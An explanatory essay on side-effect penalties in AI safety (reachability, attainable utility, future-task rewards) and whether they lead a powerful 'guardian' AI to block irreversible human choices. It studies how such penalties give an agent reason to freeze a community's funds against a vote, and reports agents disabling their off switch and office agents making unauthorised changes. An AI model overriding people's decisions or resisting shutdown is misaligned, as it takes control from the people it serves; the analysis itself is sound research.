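# Do Penalties for Lost Options Treat Irreversible Human Choices as Harms?

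## Side effects, irreversible choices and the idea of a guardian

In artificial intelligence research, a side effect is a change that an AI system causes but its task did not require. For example, a robot might break a vase while carrying a box across a room. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have proposed general penalties for side effects, which a designer can add to a system's objective without first listing everything the system must leave alone. Several of these penalties score the system by how many future states of the world it could still bring about after acting, or how much value it could still attain. Breaking a vase lowers the score because no later action can repair the vase.

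People also close off possibilities. They spend savings, fell old trees and abolish offices, often deliberately and for good reasons. The design of a penalty on lost possibilities determines whether it treats these decisions like the broken vase. This matters little for a box-carrying robot. It would matter much more for a powerful system with a mandate to protect humanity's future, because that system could stop people from acting on their decisions.

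### The vase and the omelette

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the familiar example of a side effect. A designer rewards a robot only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. Even if the robot works correctly, it will probably knock the vase over. Because the objective leaves out the vase, it gives the vase a value of zero, and the robot scores better by breaking the vase if that saves even a little time.

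A designer who anticipates that the vase might be broken can deduct points for it, but Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalise every possible disruption, such as short-circuiting a socket or damaging a wall. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) describes a designer who forbids the system to kill anyone, then has to add bans on imprisoning people and on reducing their happiness or liberty, with more bans needed as the system becomes more powerful. The paper proposes requiring the system to have a low impact on the world instead.

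Language models that work with office software show a similar fault. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 tasks involving e-mail, calendars and support tickets, and recorded every change that the user had not authorised. Such changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. The 12.8% includes deliberately ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question but the goal counted as met whatever it did. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of the successful runs still contained an unauthorised change. The benchmark measures whether changes were authorised, not whether they were harmful, but some of the actions such agents take are irreversible. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out that no filter can bring back a deleted file, a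 sent e-mail or a completed payment. To score the runs, the experimenters had to write down which changes the user had authorised for each task, work that general penalties are meant to avoid.

The attempt assumes that the current state of the world tends to reflect what people want. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average because they disturb a status quo that may reflect human preferences. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021), a review of the field, makes the same point. People have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so a penalty on large changes can roughly substitute for everything the designer forgot to mention. Somebody put the vase on the table, which is a fair reason to stop a robot from disturbing it, but a much weaker reason to stop the room's owner, whose preferences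 gave the arrangement its value and who may now prefer another. Amodei and colleagues treated side effects as a proxy for harm to other people's interests, and noted that a side effect everyone likes need not be avoided.

Some breakages are a necessary part of the task rather than side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare breaking a vase with making an omelette. An agent walking from one point to another can go round the vase by taking a little longer, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. Both breakages are permanent, and a useful penalty must discourage breaking the vase while tolerating breaking the eggs.

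Researchers describe side effects using the vocabulary of the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice. A state is a complete description of the modelled world at one moment. At each step the agent takes an action, and the action and the current state determine the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Reward is a number the agent receives at each step, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the largest expected total reward. Discounting makes later reward count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now is worth 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35.

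In these terms Krakovna and colleagues write what the agent receives at each step as

r(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) − β · d(s<sub>t+1</sub>; s′<sub>t+1</sub>)

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the resulting state departs from a comparison state, the baseline, and β sets how heavily the departure weighs. Suppose that walking through the vase saves time worth 0.1, that a finished omelette earns 10, and that either breakage costs 1 after weighting. The agent then goes round the vase and breaks the eggs. The penalty itself contains no information about vases or eggs; the size of the task reward does the sorting.

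### Rewarding the way back

The early methods checked only whether the agent could still return to where it began. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) considered this question for robots that learn by trial and error. Most learning algorithms of the time assumed that an agent can reach any state from any other, so that, in their words, "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". That assumption is false for a model helicopter, which cannot recover from a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore allowed only policies under which the helicopter could get back to its home state, with at least a chosen probability, if someone halted the experiment at an unannounced moment. A novice pilot who hovers low enough to land safely by cutting the engine follows much the same rule.

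In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together, one for the task and one, the reset policy, that earned reward for restoring conditions like those at the start. Before each action, the program checked the reset policy's estimate of its future reward, which in the simplest case is the probability of a successful return. If the estimate fell below a threshold, the program cancelled the action and switched to the reset policy. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced the number of times the experimenters had to reset the world themselves by 78%. In a simulated pushing task, the method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half as many of these resets. The main practical aim was to save this labour, because a robot learns nothing while it waits for someone to reset its surroundings.

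Eysenbach and colleagues also offered an intuition about safety, that a reversible sequence of actions is safe because one can always undo it. Requiring an agent to be able to go back is attractive because it calls only for a record of the starting state, with no list of fragile objects or theory of what people value. A rule against doing harm would need an account of harm, and nobody knows how to write a complete one. Reversibility also means that someone can later have the agent's actions undone.

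The method depends, however, on mistakes being fairly easy to recover from. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) uses simulated tasks with a setting that makes recovery harder while leaving the goal achievable. In one task, an agent has to get past a sink whose pull exceeds the agent's own strength, and the setting widens the sink. At the maximum setting, agents trained with the 2017 method ended nearly every test run trapped. With the same layout but a weaker pull, none did. This result concerns learning without outside resets, where even a small constant risk of entering a trap becomes a near-certainty over time. It does not show whether a way back is the right thing to reward.

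An agent that makes an omelette cannot return to its starting state, because a broken egg cannot be restored. If a designer makes the ability to return an absolute requirement, the agent may never crack an egg, however large the reward for breakfast. If the designer instead penalizes losing that ability, the agent incurs the full penalty with the first egg. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, observed that breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire would then score alike, since the agent cannot return after either one. Once an agent's task has required one irreversible act, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid another. Relative reachability, which averages the loss of reachability over all states, was a response to this defect.

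### A guardian for humanity

Researchers designed these penalties for agents with limited tasks, not for guardians. The agents carry boxes, cook omelettes and delete viruses, and the penalty is subtracted from their reward for doing so. In the 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues chose the heaviest weight on future tasks that still let the agent finish its current one. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a penalty that would work even for a superintelligent machine, but they still gave that machine limited goals, such as filtering the spam in one account or curing one person's cancer.

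A guardian is a hypothetical, very capable AI system charged with protecting humanity and its future options. The box-carrying robot has a separate task, and protection only limits how it does that task. The thought experiment is useful because it removes the separate task and makes protection the guardian's only job.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described one proposal for a protective AI, a system somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of many robots. The Nanny would delay the Singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, until humanity had worked out what kind of Singularity it wanted. Goertzel argued that technology keeps lowering the skill and money needed for mass destruction, that people will become less able to police it, and that a temporary overseer would be easier to build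 than a superintelligence that reliably shares human values. The Nanny would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. A journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a Nanny that would prevent a Singularity permanently.

Two of the Nanny's preprogrammed goals directly affect human decisions. One is to prevent the development of technologies that would threaten its other goals, so it is designed to block some human choices. The other is a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance. This inhibition restrains the Nanny's own actions, but it does not settle what the Nanny should do when people vote for something that its other goals rule out. Goertzel called the idea of such a guardian odious and compared it with government, which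 he also found odious but necessary. Switching on the Nanny would itself be irreversible. Goertzel replied only "Oops" to the objection that people might discover a fatal flaw only after the launch, when they could no longer undo it.

According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disputed the claim that a Nanny would be easier to build than a friendly superintelligence. They argued that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems. If they are right, a builder without a full account of human values might well choose a simpler goal, and "keep humanity's options open" is an obvious candidate.

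*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises two milder guardians that the physicist Max Tegmark imagined in his book *Life 3.0*. The "Gatekeeper" interferes only as much as it must to prevent a second superintelligence, but technological progress stalls for ever as a result. The "Protector God" raises human happiness through interventions that preserve people's feeling of controlling their own destiny, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. People could have that feeling while controlling very little. Neither Goertzel's list of goals nor these two sketches include a score for lost options, which the thought experiment adds.

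### Choices that people cannot take back

An irreversible human choice is a decision by people, not by the machine, that makes a previously reachable state unreachable. The smallest example in the technical literature is a person eating a meal. Krakovna and colleagues note in their 2020 paper that this makes any later task involving the food impossible.

For a larger example, suppose a community has a bequest of money that it cannot replace. It can keep the money, spend it on a library, spend it on a dam, or burn it. Keeping the money leaves all four options open, and any other choice rules out the rest. Building the library and burning the money are alike in that narrow respect, though hardly anyone would call the library a harm.

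Institutions are a different kind of case. Suppose the same community votes to replace the appointed council that has governed it for two centuries with an elected assembly. A later vote could create another council but could not recreate the old one, whose authority lay in an unbroken succession and in unwritten customs.

Read literally, the definition covers almost everything people do. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that any action or failure to act changes the future subtly but irreversibly. If a state is a complete description of the world, no one ever returns to exactly the same one. What counts as lost therefore depends on which features the model records. The library would count as a pure loss in a model that tracked only the reserve's balance, and the end of the old council would not count at all in a model with no entry for custom.

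Amodei and colleagues noted in 2016 that an agent penalised for any distance from the starting state would avoid making changes itself and would also resist changes made by other agents. Later measures of side effects are more refined, but a guardian would have far more power to act on them than a cleaning robot has. Would a system that penalises lost options resist people's irreversible choices?

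## How the penalties measure a lost option

The answer depends first on what the system counts as a loss. A penalty of the form β · d(s; s′) compares the current state s with a baseline s′, and a designer can choose the baseline and the difference measure d separately. The proposed measures vary considerably in detail, but most start from a definition of what it means for an agent to be able to bring about a state.

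### Reachability

In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max<sub>π</sub> E[γ<sub>r</sub><sup>N</sup>]

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y when it follows the policy π. N can vary by chance, so E takes the average. The discount factor γ<sub>r</sub> lies between 0 and 1, and "max" selects the policy that gives the highest result. If the agent needs ten steps and γ<sub>r</sub> is 0.99, R is about 0.90. If the agent can never get there, R is 0. Every state is fully reachable from itself, so R(x; x) is 1. Setting γ<sub>r</sub> to 1 removes discounting, and R then equals the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach y, however long it takes.

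The simplest measure built on this definition is unreachability:

d<sub>UR</sub>(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

This penalty measures how hard it would be to get from the current state back to the baseline. Without discounting, it penalizes only irreversible changes. With discounting, it also penalizes changes that take a long time to undo.

The unreachability penalty reaches its maximum of 1 after the first irreversible act, so later damage can't increase it. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the problem in the Box gridworld, a small world of squares in which the agent has to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer path pushes the box to the right, and the agent can later push it back. But the agent then stands on the other side of the box, so this path also makes the exact starting state unreachable.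 Both paths receive the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the shorter one. On a scale where 1 is the best possible performance and 0 means the box ends up in the corner, agents with this penalty scored 0 with every baseline tested.

Relative reachability was the remedy. It looks at every state, not only the baseline:

d<sub>RR</sub>(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ<sub>x</sub> max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here S is the set of all states and |S| is the number of states. For each state x, the formula subtracts the current reachability of x from its reachability in the baseline. It replaces negative differences with 0, so gains are ignored and the penalty is truncated, and then averages the results over all states. In the Box gridworld, pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, while pushing it to the right makes far fewer states unreachable. The penalty therefore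 depends on how much damage an action does. Agents that used it performed near-optimally with every baseline.

### The reserve in four states

The community's bequest illustrates how the average applies to a human decision. Suppose the model has four states: Kept, Library, Dam and Burned. An agent that administers the reserve can reach all four from Kept, but once in any of the other three it can only stay there. There is no discounting, and the baseline is Kept.

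Once the library is built, the agent has lost Kept, Dam and Burned, each of which was fully reachable before. It has not lost Library, so the penalty is (1 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4, or 3/4. If the reserve burns instead, the agent has lost Kept, Library and Dam, and the penalty is again 3/4.

| State now | States still reachable | Unreachability of Kept | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept, Library, Dam, Burned | 0 | 0 |
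| Library | Library | 1 | 3/4 |
| Dam | Dam | 1 | 3/4 |
| Burned | Burned | 1 | 3/4 |

A third of the library's penalty comes from losing the option to burn the money. The formula gives this loss the same weight as the loss of the dam.

A more detailed model could give the library and the fire different scores. Suppose the community could later turn the library into a school and back again. With School as a fifth state, building the library loses three of the five states and the fire loses four, so the scores are 0.6 and 0.8. Magnitude sensitivity is meant to produce this difference, since the fire leaves only ashes, which can't be put to another use as the library can.

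But finer distinctions can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the model instead divides Burned into ten states, one for each pattern in which the agent could rake the ashes. The model now has thirteen states. Building the library loses twelve of them and scores 12/13. Burning the money loses only three and scores 3/13, because the agent can still rake the ashes into any of the ten patterns. Nobody would deliberately build this model for a reserve of four options, but a realistic model has millions of states and nobody inspects them all, so a similar division could go unnoticed.

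### Attainable utility

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed measuring what an agent could achieve instead of where it could go. Attainable utility is the most reward an agent could collect from a state under a given reward function. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, the measure is

d<sub>AU</sub>(s; s′) = (1/|𝓡|) · Σ<sub>r</sub> |V<sub>r</sub>(s′) − V<sub>r</sub>(s)|

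where 𝓡 is a set of auxiliary reward functions, which serve only to calculate the penalty, and V<sub>r</sub>(s) is the largest discounted total of reward r that the agent can collect starting from s. The vertical bars turn every difference into a positive number, so this is an absolute penalty and gains count as well as losses.

The original version compares each action with doing nothing, written ∅. Q<sub>r</sub>(s, a) is the most reward under r that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. The penalty adds up |Q<sub>r</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>r</sub>(s, ∅)| over the auxiliary functions. Turner and colleagues divided this total by the sum of the Q<sub>r</sub>(s, ∅), so that the units of reward would not matter, and multiplied it by a number λ, which loosely expresses how strongly the designer suspects that the task reward is wrong.

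That suspicion motivates the whole method. A designer who notices a mistake in the reward function can correct it, but the correction is useless if the agent has already wrecked the factory. The agent should therefore preserve its ability to do well under the correct reward function, which nobody yet knows. Wrecking expensive equipment or spilling paint across the floor interferes with many goals, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will often protect its ability to pursue the right one too. In the gridworld experiments, as few as five randomly drawn reward functions were enough to prevent most side effects.

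Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which an agent can easily disturb fragile patterns of living cells. Relative reachability is hard to use at that size because the number of state pairs grows with the square of the number of states. With a single auxiliary reward function, which the program derived from random exploration, the method reduced the disturbance to between 28% and 75% of the level caused by an agent without a penalty, depending on the task. A later version of the method, in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), keeps the absolute difference but replaces attainable reward with arbitrary scoring functions.

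With random reward functions, the library and the fire get the same expected penalty. Suppose the designer draws a random reward between 0 and 1 for each of the four states, and the value of a state is the highest reward the agent can end up with from there. The value of Library is its own reward, which averages 0.5. The value of Kept is the highest of the four rewards, which averages 0.8. The expected penalty is therefore 0.3 for the library, the dam and the fire, because a random reward function is as likely to assign a high reward to the fire as to the library or the dam.

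A designer could choose the functions by hand. If one function gives 1 for a library and another gives 1 for a dam, building either one incurs a penalty of 1/2, and the fire incurs a penalty of 1. This ranking is sensible, but it comes from the designer's opinion about what the reserve is for, and the random functions were supposed to make such opinions unnecessary.

Turner and colleagues used the absolute difference, which penalises an agent for gaining capability as well as losing it, because they wanted agents to accept correction. An agent about to be switched off could collect more reward under almost any reward function if it disabled the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues also found in tests that, when the comparison was with doing nothing, agents with truncated penalties, which count only losses, disabled the off switch and agents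 with absolute penalties did not.

An absolute penalty also discourages welcome changes. Suppose a fire is about to consume the reserve and the agent puts it out. The agent can now reach Kept, Library and Dam, three states it would have lost if the fire had continued. The truncated version of relative reachability assigns no penalty to the rescue, while the absolute version assigns 3/4, the same penalty as for burning the money.

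### Future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues approached the same idea from the opposite direction in 2020. Side effects matter, they argued, because someone may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same environment. They therefore rewarded the agent for the tasks it would still be able to do:

r<sub>aux</sub>(s) = β · D(s) · Σ<sub>i</sub> F(i) · V<sub>i</sub>(s)

Each future task i consists of reaching one goal state, which gives a reward of 1. F(i) is the probability that task i comes next. V<sub>i</sub>(s) measures how reachable the goal is from s, as the expected value of γ<sup>N</sup>, where N is the number of steps from s to the goal. β sets the importance of future tasks relative to the current one, and D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ if it does not. Krakovna and colleagues gave every state the same probability of being the next goal, so F(i) = 1/|S|.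 They expected such simple goals to cover more complicated ones. For example, an agent that has broken neither of two vases can also do a task that needs both.

If F puts all its probability on the starting state, the formula becomes the older reward for being able to return. With equal probabilities, β set to 1 and negligible discounting, an agent that finishes its task in Kept gets 1 and one that finishes in Library, Dam or Burned gets 1/4, so the difference is again 3/4.

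A second version adds an imaginary reference agent that starts from a baseline state and pursues the same goal. A future task gives a reward only when both agents have reached the goal. If the environment is deterministic and the two agents need n and n′ steps, the task's value is the smaller of γ<sup>n</sup> and γ<sup>n′</sup>. Krakovna and colleagues showed that this produces the same incentives as relative reachability.

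They also tested a harder variant of the Box gridworld, in which boxes stand between the agent and some coins. Coins disappear when the agent collects them, so completing the task always makes the starting state unreachable. With two boxes, an agent rewarded for reversibility got both stuck where it could no longer move them, as did an agent with no safety term. An agent with the exact future-task reward got neither stuck. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory, and an approximation learned by a neural network still left about one box stuck per run.

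### The form they share

In a later version of their 2018 paper, which takes in the work of Turner and colleagues, Krakovna and colleagues showed that relative reachability and attainable utility are instances of one general formula:

d(s; s′) = Σ<sub>x</sub> w<sub>x</sub> · f(V<sub>x</sub>(s′) − V<sub>x</sub>(s))

Here x is a source of value, V<sub>x</sub>(s) is how much of that value the agent can attain from state s, w<sub>x</sub> is a weight, and f converts each difference into a penalty. Unreachability also fits this formula, with the baseline state as the only source of value, because the baseline is always fully reachable from itself.

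| Measure | Source of value | Value from state s | Weight | Function of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | The baseline state | Its reachability | 1 | Truncated |
| Relative reachability | Every state | Its reachability | 1/\|S\| | Truncated |
| Attainable utility | Each auxiliary reward function | Most reward attainable | 1/\|𝓡\| | Absolute |
| Future tasks with a baseline, no chance events | Each possible goal | Reachability of the goal | F(i) | Truncated |

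These measures take the differences one source at a time, so a new option cannot make up for a lost one. Empowerment, an older measure, instead tracks how much control an agent's actions give it over the future as a whole. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that swaps one object for another and destroys the first. Its empowerment may not change, so a penalty on lost empowerment could miss the destruction. Relative reachability counts the loss because some states that were reachable no longer are.

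The general formula contains no term for who caused the loss. It compares two states, so Library scores 3/4 whether the community voted for the library or the agent built it against the vote. Burned also scores 3/4 whether the cause was lightning, a careless treasurer or the agent. A modeller could include the cause in the state description, making "library after a vote" and "library without a vote" separate states. With equal weights, the two would still have the same score, 4/5 in a model of five states. Causes can affect the penalty only through the choice of baseline, which may or may not already include what other people did.

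The equal weights cause a separate problem. Even if the agent caused everything that happened, the formula would treat a good that somebody chose the same as an accident, because both leave one of four states reachable.

The maximum in the definition of R runs over the agent's policies, so R measures what the agent could bring about, not what people could. Suppose the agent changes the lock on the reserve and keeps the only key. The community can no longer build anything, but the agent can still reach all four states, so the penalty is zero if the model does not record who holds the key. Now suppose the community moves the money into a vault that the agent cannot open, and will not open it at the agent's request. The penalty rises because the agent has lost access to every use of the money, even though people have lost nothing. A Markov decision process with a single agent treats people as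 part of the environment, so a state counts as reachable if the agent could persuade or pressure somebody into bringing it about. Measures of people's own options exist, but they need a model of what people can do and want.

### Counting options in the theory of freedom

Economists encountered the problem of counting every option equally decades before computer scientists did. In welfare economics, an opportunity set is the set of options open to a person, and some economists try to rank these sets by how much freedom they offer. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that only one ranking satisfies three plausible axioms, and they described it as "the naive principle of simply counting the number of available options".

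The axioms are easy to state with the reserve:

- Any two sets with a single option offer the same freedom. Having only Library is as free as having only Burned.
- Two options offer more freedom than either one alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing the same option from both, does not change how the sets compare.

The proof starts from the tie between Library alone and Burned alone. Adding Dam to both sets preserves the tie, so Library and Dam together tie with Burned and Dam together. Repeating such steps shows that any two sets of equal size tie. If one set is larger than another, it contains a subset that ties with the smaller set. The second and third axioms imply that the larger set offers more freedom than this subset, and therefore more than the smaller set.

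Relative reachability applies the same rule when there is no discounting or randomness and every state the agent can reach now was also reachable from the baseline. In that case, the penalty is the number of states reachable from the baseline minus the number reachable now, divided by the total number of states. For the reserve, the penalty is (4 − 1)/4.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakened the axioms in turn to find out which one forces options to count equally. If an extra option must not reduce freedom but need not increase it, the only additional ranking allowed is the trivial one in which all sets tie. If the third axiom covers only additions and not removals, rankings that count options up to some ceiling also become possible. None of these rankings depends on what the options are. The first axiom, which makes all single options equal, forces equal counting,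 and Foster suggests that dropping it could allow a weighted count, with a separate value for each option. He writes of the "profound arbitrariness" of ranking sets by their size.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that counting options ignores what they are worth. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, had already distinguished the intrinsic value of having a choice from its instrumental role in getting something better. His own approach measures the freedom to achieve ways of living that people "value and have reason to value", a phrase Foster repeats. Hardly anyone has reason to value the option of burning the bequest, so such a measure would penalize the library little or not at all for removing it. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* defends a similar condition, that adding an option does not make a choice intrinsically more valuable if every rational person must rank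 the new option below those already available. But it also finds that this condition and four other attractive ones cannot all hold together, which makes it hard to agree on a replacement for the count.

The first axiom has some merit as an account of freedom. Sen calls it the Principle of No Choice, and a community left with a library and no money has no more choice about the bequest than one left with ashes. The axiom becomes misleading when someone uses the count to measure harm, because the two communities are equally free in this narrow respect even though one of them has a library.

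Later economists tried to refine the count. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, surveys several of these attempts, including a rule Pattanaik and Xu published in 2000 that sorts similar options into groups and counts the groups. Applied to the reserve, the rule would put all ten patterns of ash into one group and remove the absurd result that the fire scored better than the library. But it would still count the ash group as equal to the library.

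Another approach starts from preferences. If a person's preferences are fixed and known, a set of options is worth only as much as the best option in it. If she may change her mind, the other options have option value. Foster gives the example of Jill, a graduate torn between teaching and civil engineering, who gains from keeping both open until she knows which she prefers. Foster describes a proposal by Kenneth Arrow that assigns a probability to each preference the person might turn out to have, finds the value of the best option under each, and averages those values, weighted by probability.

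Attainable utility works in much the same way, but uses auxiliary reward functions instead of possible preferences. Foster also notes that if every possible preference is equally likely, Arrow's method can reduce to the simple count. This explains why the random reward functions gave the library and the fire the same score. The best of k independent random draws between 0 and 1 averages k/(k + 1), which depends only on the number of options. Drawing preferences at random amounts to assuming that people are as likely to want ashes as a library, so it is not a neutral way to represent ignorance about what they want.

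That assumption causes little trouble for the factory robot. Broken equipment gets in the way of nearly every goal, sensible or not, so a penalty based on almost any sample of goals will discourage breaking it. The reserve is different because spending the community's money on one use rules out all the others. Telling a good purchase from a waste therefore requires knowing which uses people care about.

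### Weighting the states

The designers of these penalties knew that equal weights were a simplification. In the paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues wrote that people often value being able to reach some states much more than others. They proposed giving each state its own weight, which an agent could learn from human feedback. For the penalty based on future tasks, they similarly suggested in 2020 that an agent could learn from people which tasks are likely to come next.

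Suppose the agent learns weights of 0.3 for Kept, 0.4 for Library, 0.3 for Dam and 0 for Burned. The penalty for building the library is now 0.6, made up of 0.3 for losing Kept, 0.3 for losing Dam and nothing for losing Burned. The penalty is 0.7 for the dam and 1 for the fire. This answers Sen's objection, at least for the reserve, and the patterns of ash no longer matter because they have zero weight.

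Learned weights also require some of the work that a general penalty was meant to save. Krakovna and colleagues were unsure how well human oversight could teach an agent a general rule for avoiding side effects, since that would depend on how varied the supervised situations were. They expected a built-in penalty to be more robust, and suggested combining it with oversight to reduce how much instruction people have to give. The agent would then start with nearly equal weights and change them only where people had taught it to. It would have had the least instruction on rare and momentous decisions, such as what to do with an irreplaceable bequest.

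A good choice can be penalized even when the weights are accurate. If the weights add up to 1 and the baseline is Kept, the penalty for ending in any of the other three states is 1 minus that state's own weight. The library would have no penalty only if it had all the weight, which would mean that nobody saw any value in keeping the money or building the dam. When people have more than one use for something, choosing any of them counts as a loss. The weights also depend only on the outcome, so the penalty for the library is 0.6 whether the community voted for it or the agent built it after the community had voted for the dam.

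## Why measuring from the starting state gives a reason to block other people

A penalty of 3/4 for a library that the community chose matters because the agent may be able to avoid it. An agent that administers the reserve can freeze the account before the builders arrive. Whether the agent gains by freezing the account depends on the baseline. The simplest baseline, and the one the early reversibility methods used, is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began.

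### How the charge adds up

Take the four-state model of the reserve again, with relative reachability as the measure and no task for the agent to do. The community has voted for the library and will build it at the next step. If the agent stands aside, the state changes from Kept to Library while the baseline remains Kept, so the agent pays 3/4. One step later nothing further has happened, but the state is still Library and the baseline is still Kept, so the agent pays another 3/4, and it goes on paying at every step after that. With a penalty weight of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the total, counted from the step in which the library appears, is

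0.75 · (1 + 0.99 + 0.99<sup>2</sup> + …) = 0.75 / (1 − 0.99) = 75

If the agent freezes the account, the state stays Kept and the total penalty is 0. The agent would give up anything less than 75 in task reward to stop people from spending their own money. Even without blocking the spending entirely, it can avoid about 48 of the 75 by holding up the builders for 100 steps, because later penalties count for less.

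Other measures change the size of the penalty but not the direction of the incentive. Unreachability gives a penalty of 1 per step once the starting state is out of reach, or 100 in total. Attainable utility with random reward functions gives an expected penalty of 0.3 per step, or 30 in total. If the designer also chooses absolute differences, the agent is penalized when other people's actions add options, so it would have a reason to turn away a second bequest.

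The agent would resist natural change in the same way. Turner and colleagues give the example of a clock, whose moving hands take the world away from its starting state even if no one acts. Amodei and colleagues, discussing a penalty on simple distance from the starting state, noted that a spinning fan may count as a constant or constantly changing environment, depending on how the designer represents it. If the model records the position of the blades, the agent could lower its penalty by stopping the fan.

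A reward for future tasks also gives the agent a reason to block other people, even though its formula contains no starting state. If a person eats a meal, the agent loses its reward for every task involving the food. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the agent therefore has an incentive to take the food away first. They expected an agent that maximises empowerment to interfere as well.

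### A formal definition of interference

The 2020 paper turns this observation into a definition. It starts from a baseline policy π′, a default course of action such as doing nothing, and assumes that the agent should depart from the default only to complete its current task. To find out whether the safety term supplies a reason of its own, Krakovna and colleagues remove the task. They set the task reward to 0 in every state and leave the rest of the environment as it was, so that the agent receives only the auxiliary reward r<sub>aux</sub>. The value of a policy π is then

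W<sub>π</sub>(s<sub>0</sub>) = E[Σ<sub>k</sub> γ<sup>k</sup> · r<sub>aux</sub>(s<sub>k</sub>)]

where s<sub>0</sub> is the starting state and the sum runs over all steps from k = 0. An interference incentive exists if there is some policy π<sub>int</sub> for which

W<sub>π<sub>int</sub></sub>(s<sub>0</sub>) > W<sub>π′</sub>(s<sub>0</sub>)

An agent with no task can gain from leaving the default only through the safety term. In the reserve example, a penalty is a negative auxiliary reward, so doing nothing has a value of −75 and freezing the account has a value of 0. The agent therefore has an incentive to freeze the account.

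The definition does not refer to people or harm. If lightning sets fire to the reserve and the agent puts the fire out, it has departed from the default without a task to justify it, so the rescue counts as interference, just as freezing the account does. Krakovna and colleagues accept that the default may lead to bad outcomes, reasoning that the agent did not cause them and so they are not its side effects.

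Chance makes the definition harder to apply. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should leave the person alone that time, and avoid breaking the vase itself the other nine. Averaging over all ten would hide this difference. They suggested testing the default separately against each possible chance outcome, but were unsure how to do this outside a simulation.

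### The two-state example

A two-state example shows how strong the incentive can be. The agent begins in x<sub>0</sub>. Action a leads irreversibly to x<sub>1</sub>, and action b keeps the agent in x<sub>0</sub>. The default is always to choose a. In terms of the reserve, x<sub>0</sub> is Kept, x<sub>1</sub> is Library, a is standing aside and b is blocking. With probability F(0) the next task will be to reach x<sub>0</sub>, and with probability F(1) it will be to reach x<sub>1</sub>.

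From x<sub>0</sub>, the task of reaching x<sub>0</sub> is worth 1, since the agent is already there, and the task of reaching x<sub>1</sub> is worth γ, since it takes one step. From x<sub>1</sub>, the task of reaching x<sub>1</sub> is worth 1 and the task of reaching x<sub>0</sub> is worth nothing. The current task never ends in this example, so the factor D(s) is 1 − γ throughout, and the auxiliary rewards per step are

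r<sub>aux</sub>(x<sub>0</sub>) = β(1 − γ) · [F(0) + γF(1)]

r<sub>aux</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>) = β(1 − γ) · F(1)

Both policies collect r<sub>aux</sub>(x<sub>0</sub>) at the start. After that, the default policy collects r<sub>aux</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>) at every step and the blocking policy goes on collecting r<sub>aux</sub>(x<sub>0</sub>). The discounts on these later steps add up to γ + γ<sup>2</sup> + … = γ/(1 − γ), which cancels the factor 1 − γ:

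W<sub>π′</sub>(x<sub>0</sub>) = r<sub>aux</sub>(x<sub>0</sub>) + γβ · F(1)

W<sub>π<sub>int</sub></sub>(x<sub>0</sub>) = r<sub>aux</sub>(x<sub>0</sub>) + γβ · [F(0) + γF(1)]

Blocking is better when F(0) + γF(1) is greater than F(1), which is to say when

F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1)

At γ = 0.99, the agent blocks whenever F(0) > 0.01 × F(1). It allows the change only if the later state is at least 100 times as likely to be wanted as the earlier one, a probability of at least 100/101, or about 99%. The experiments use equal probabilities, so the condition is 0.5 > 0.005, and the agent blocks.

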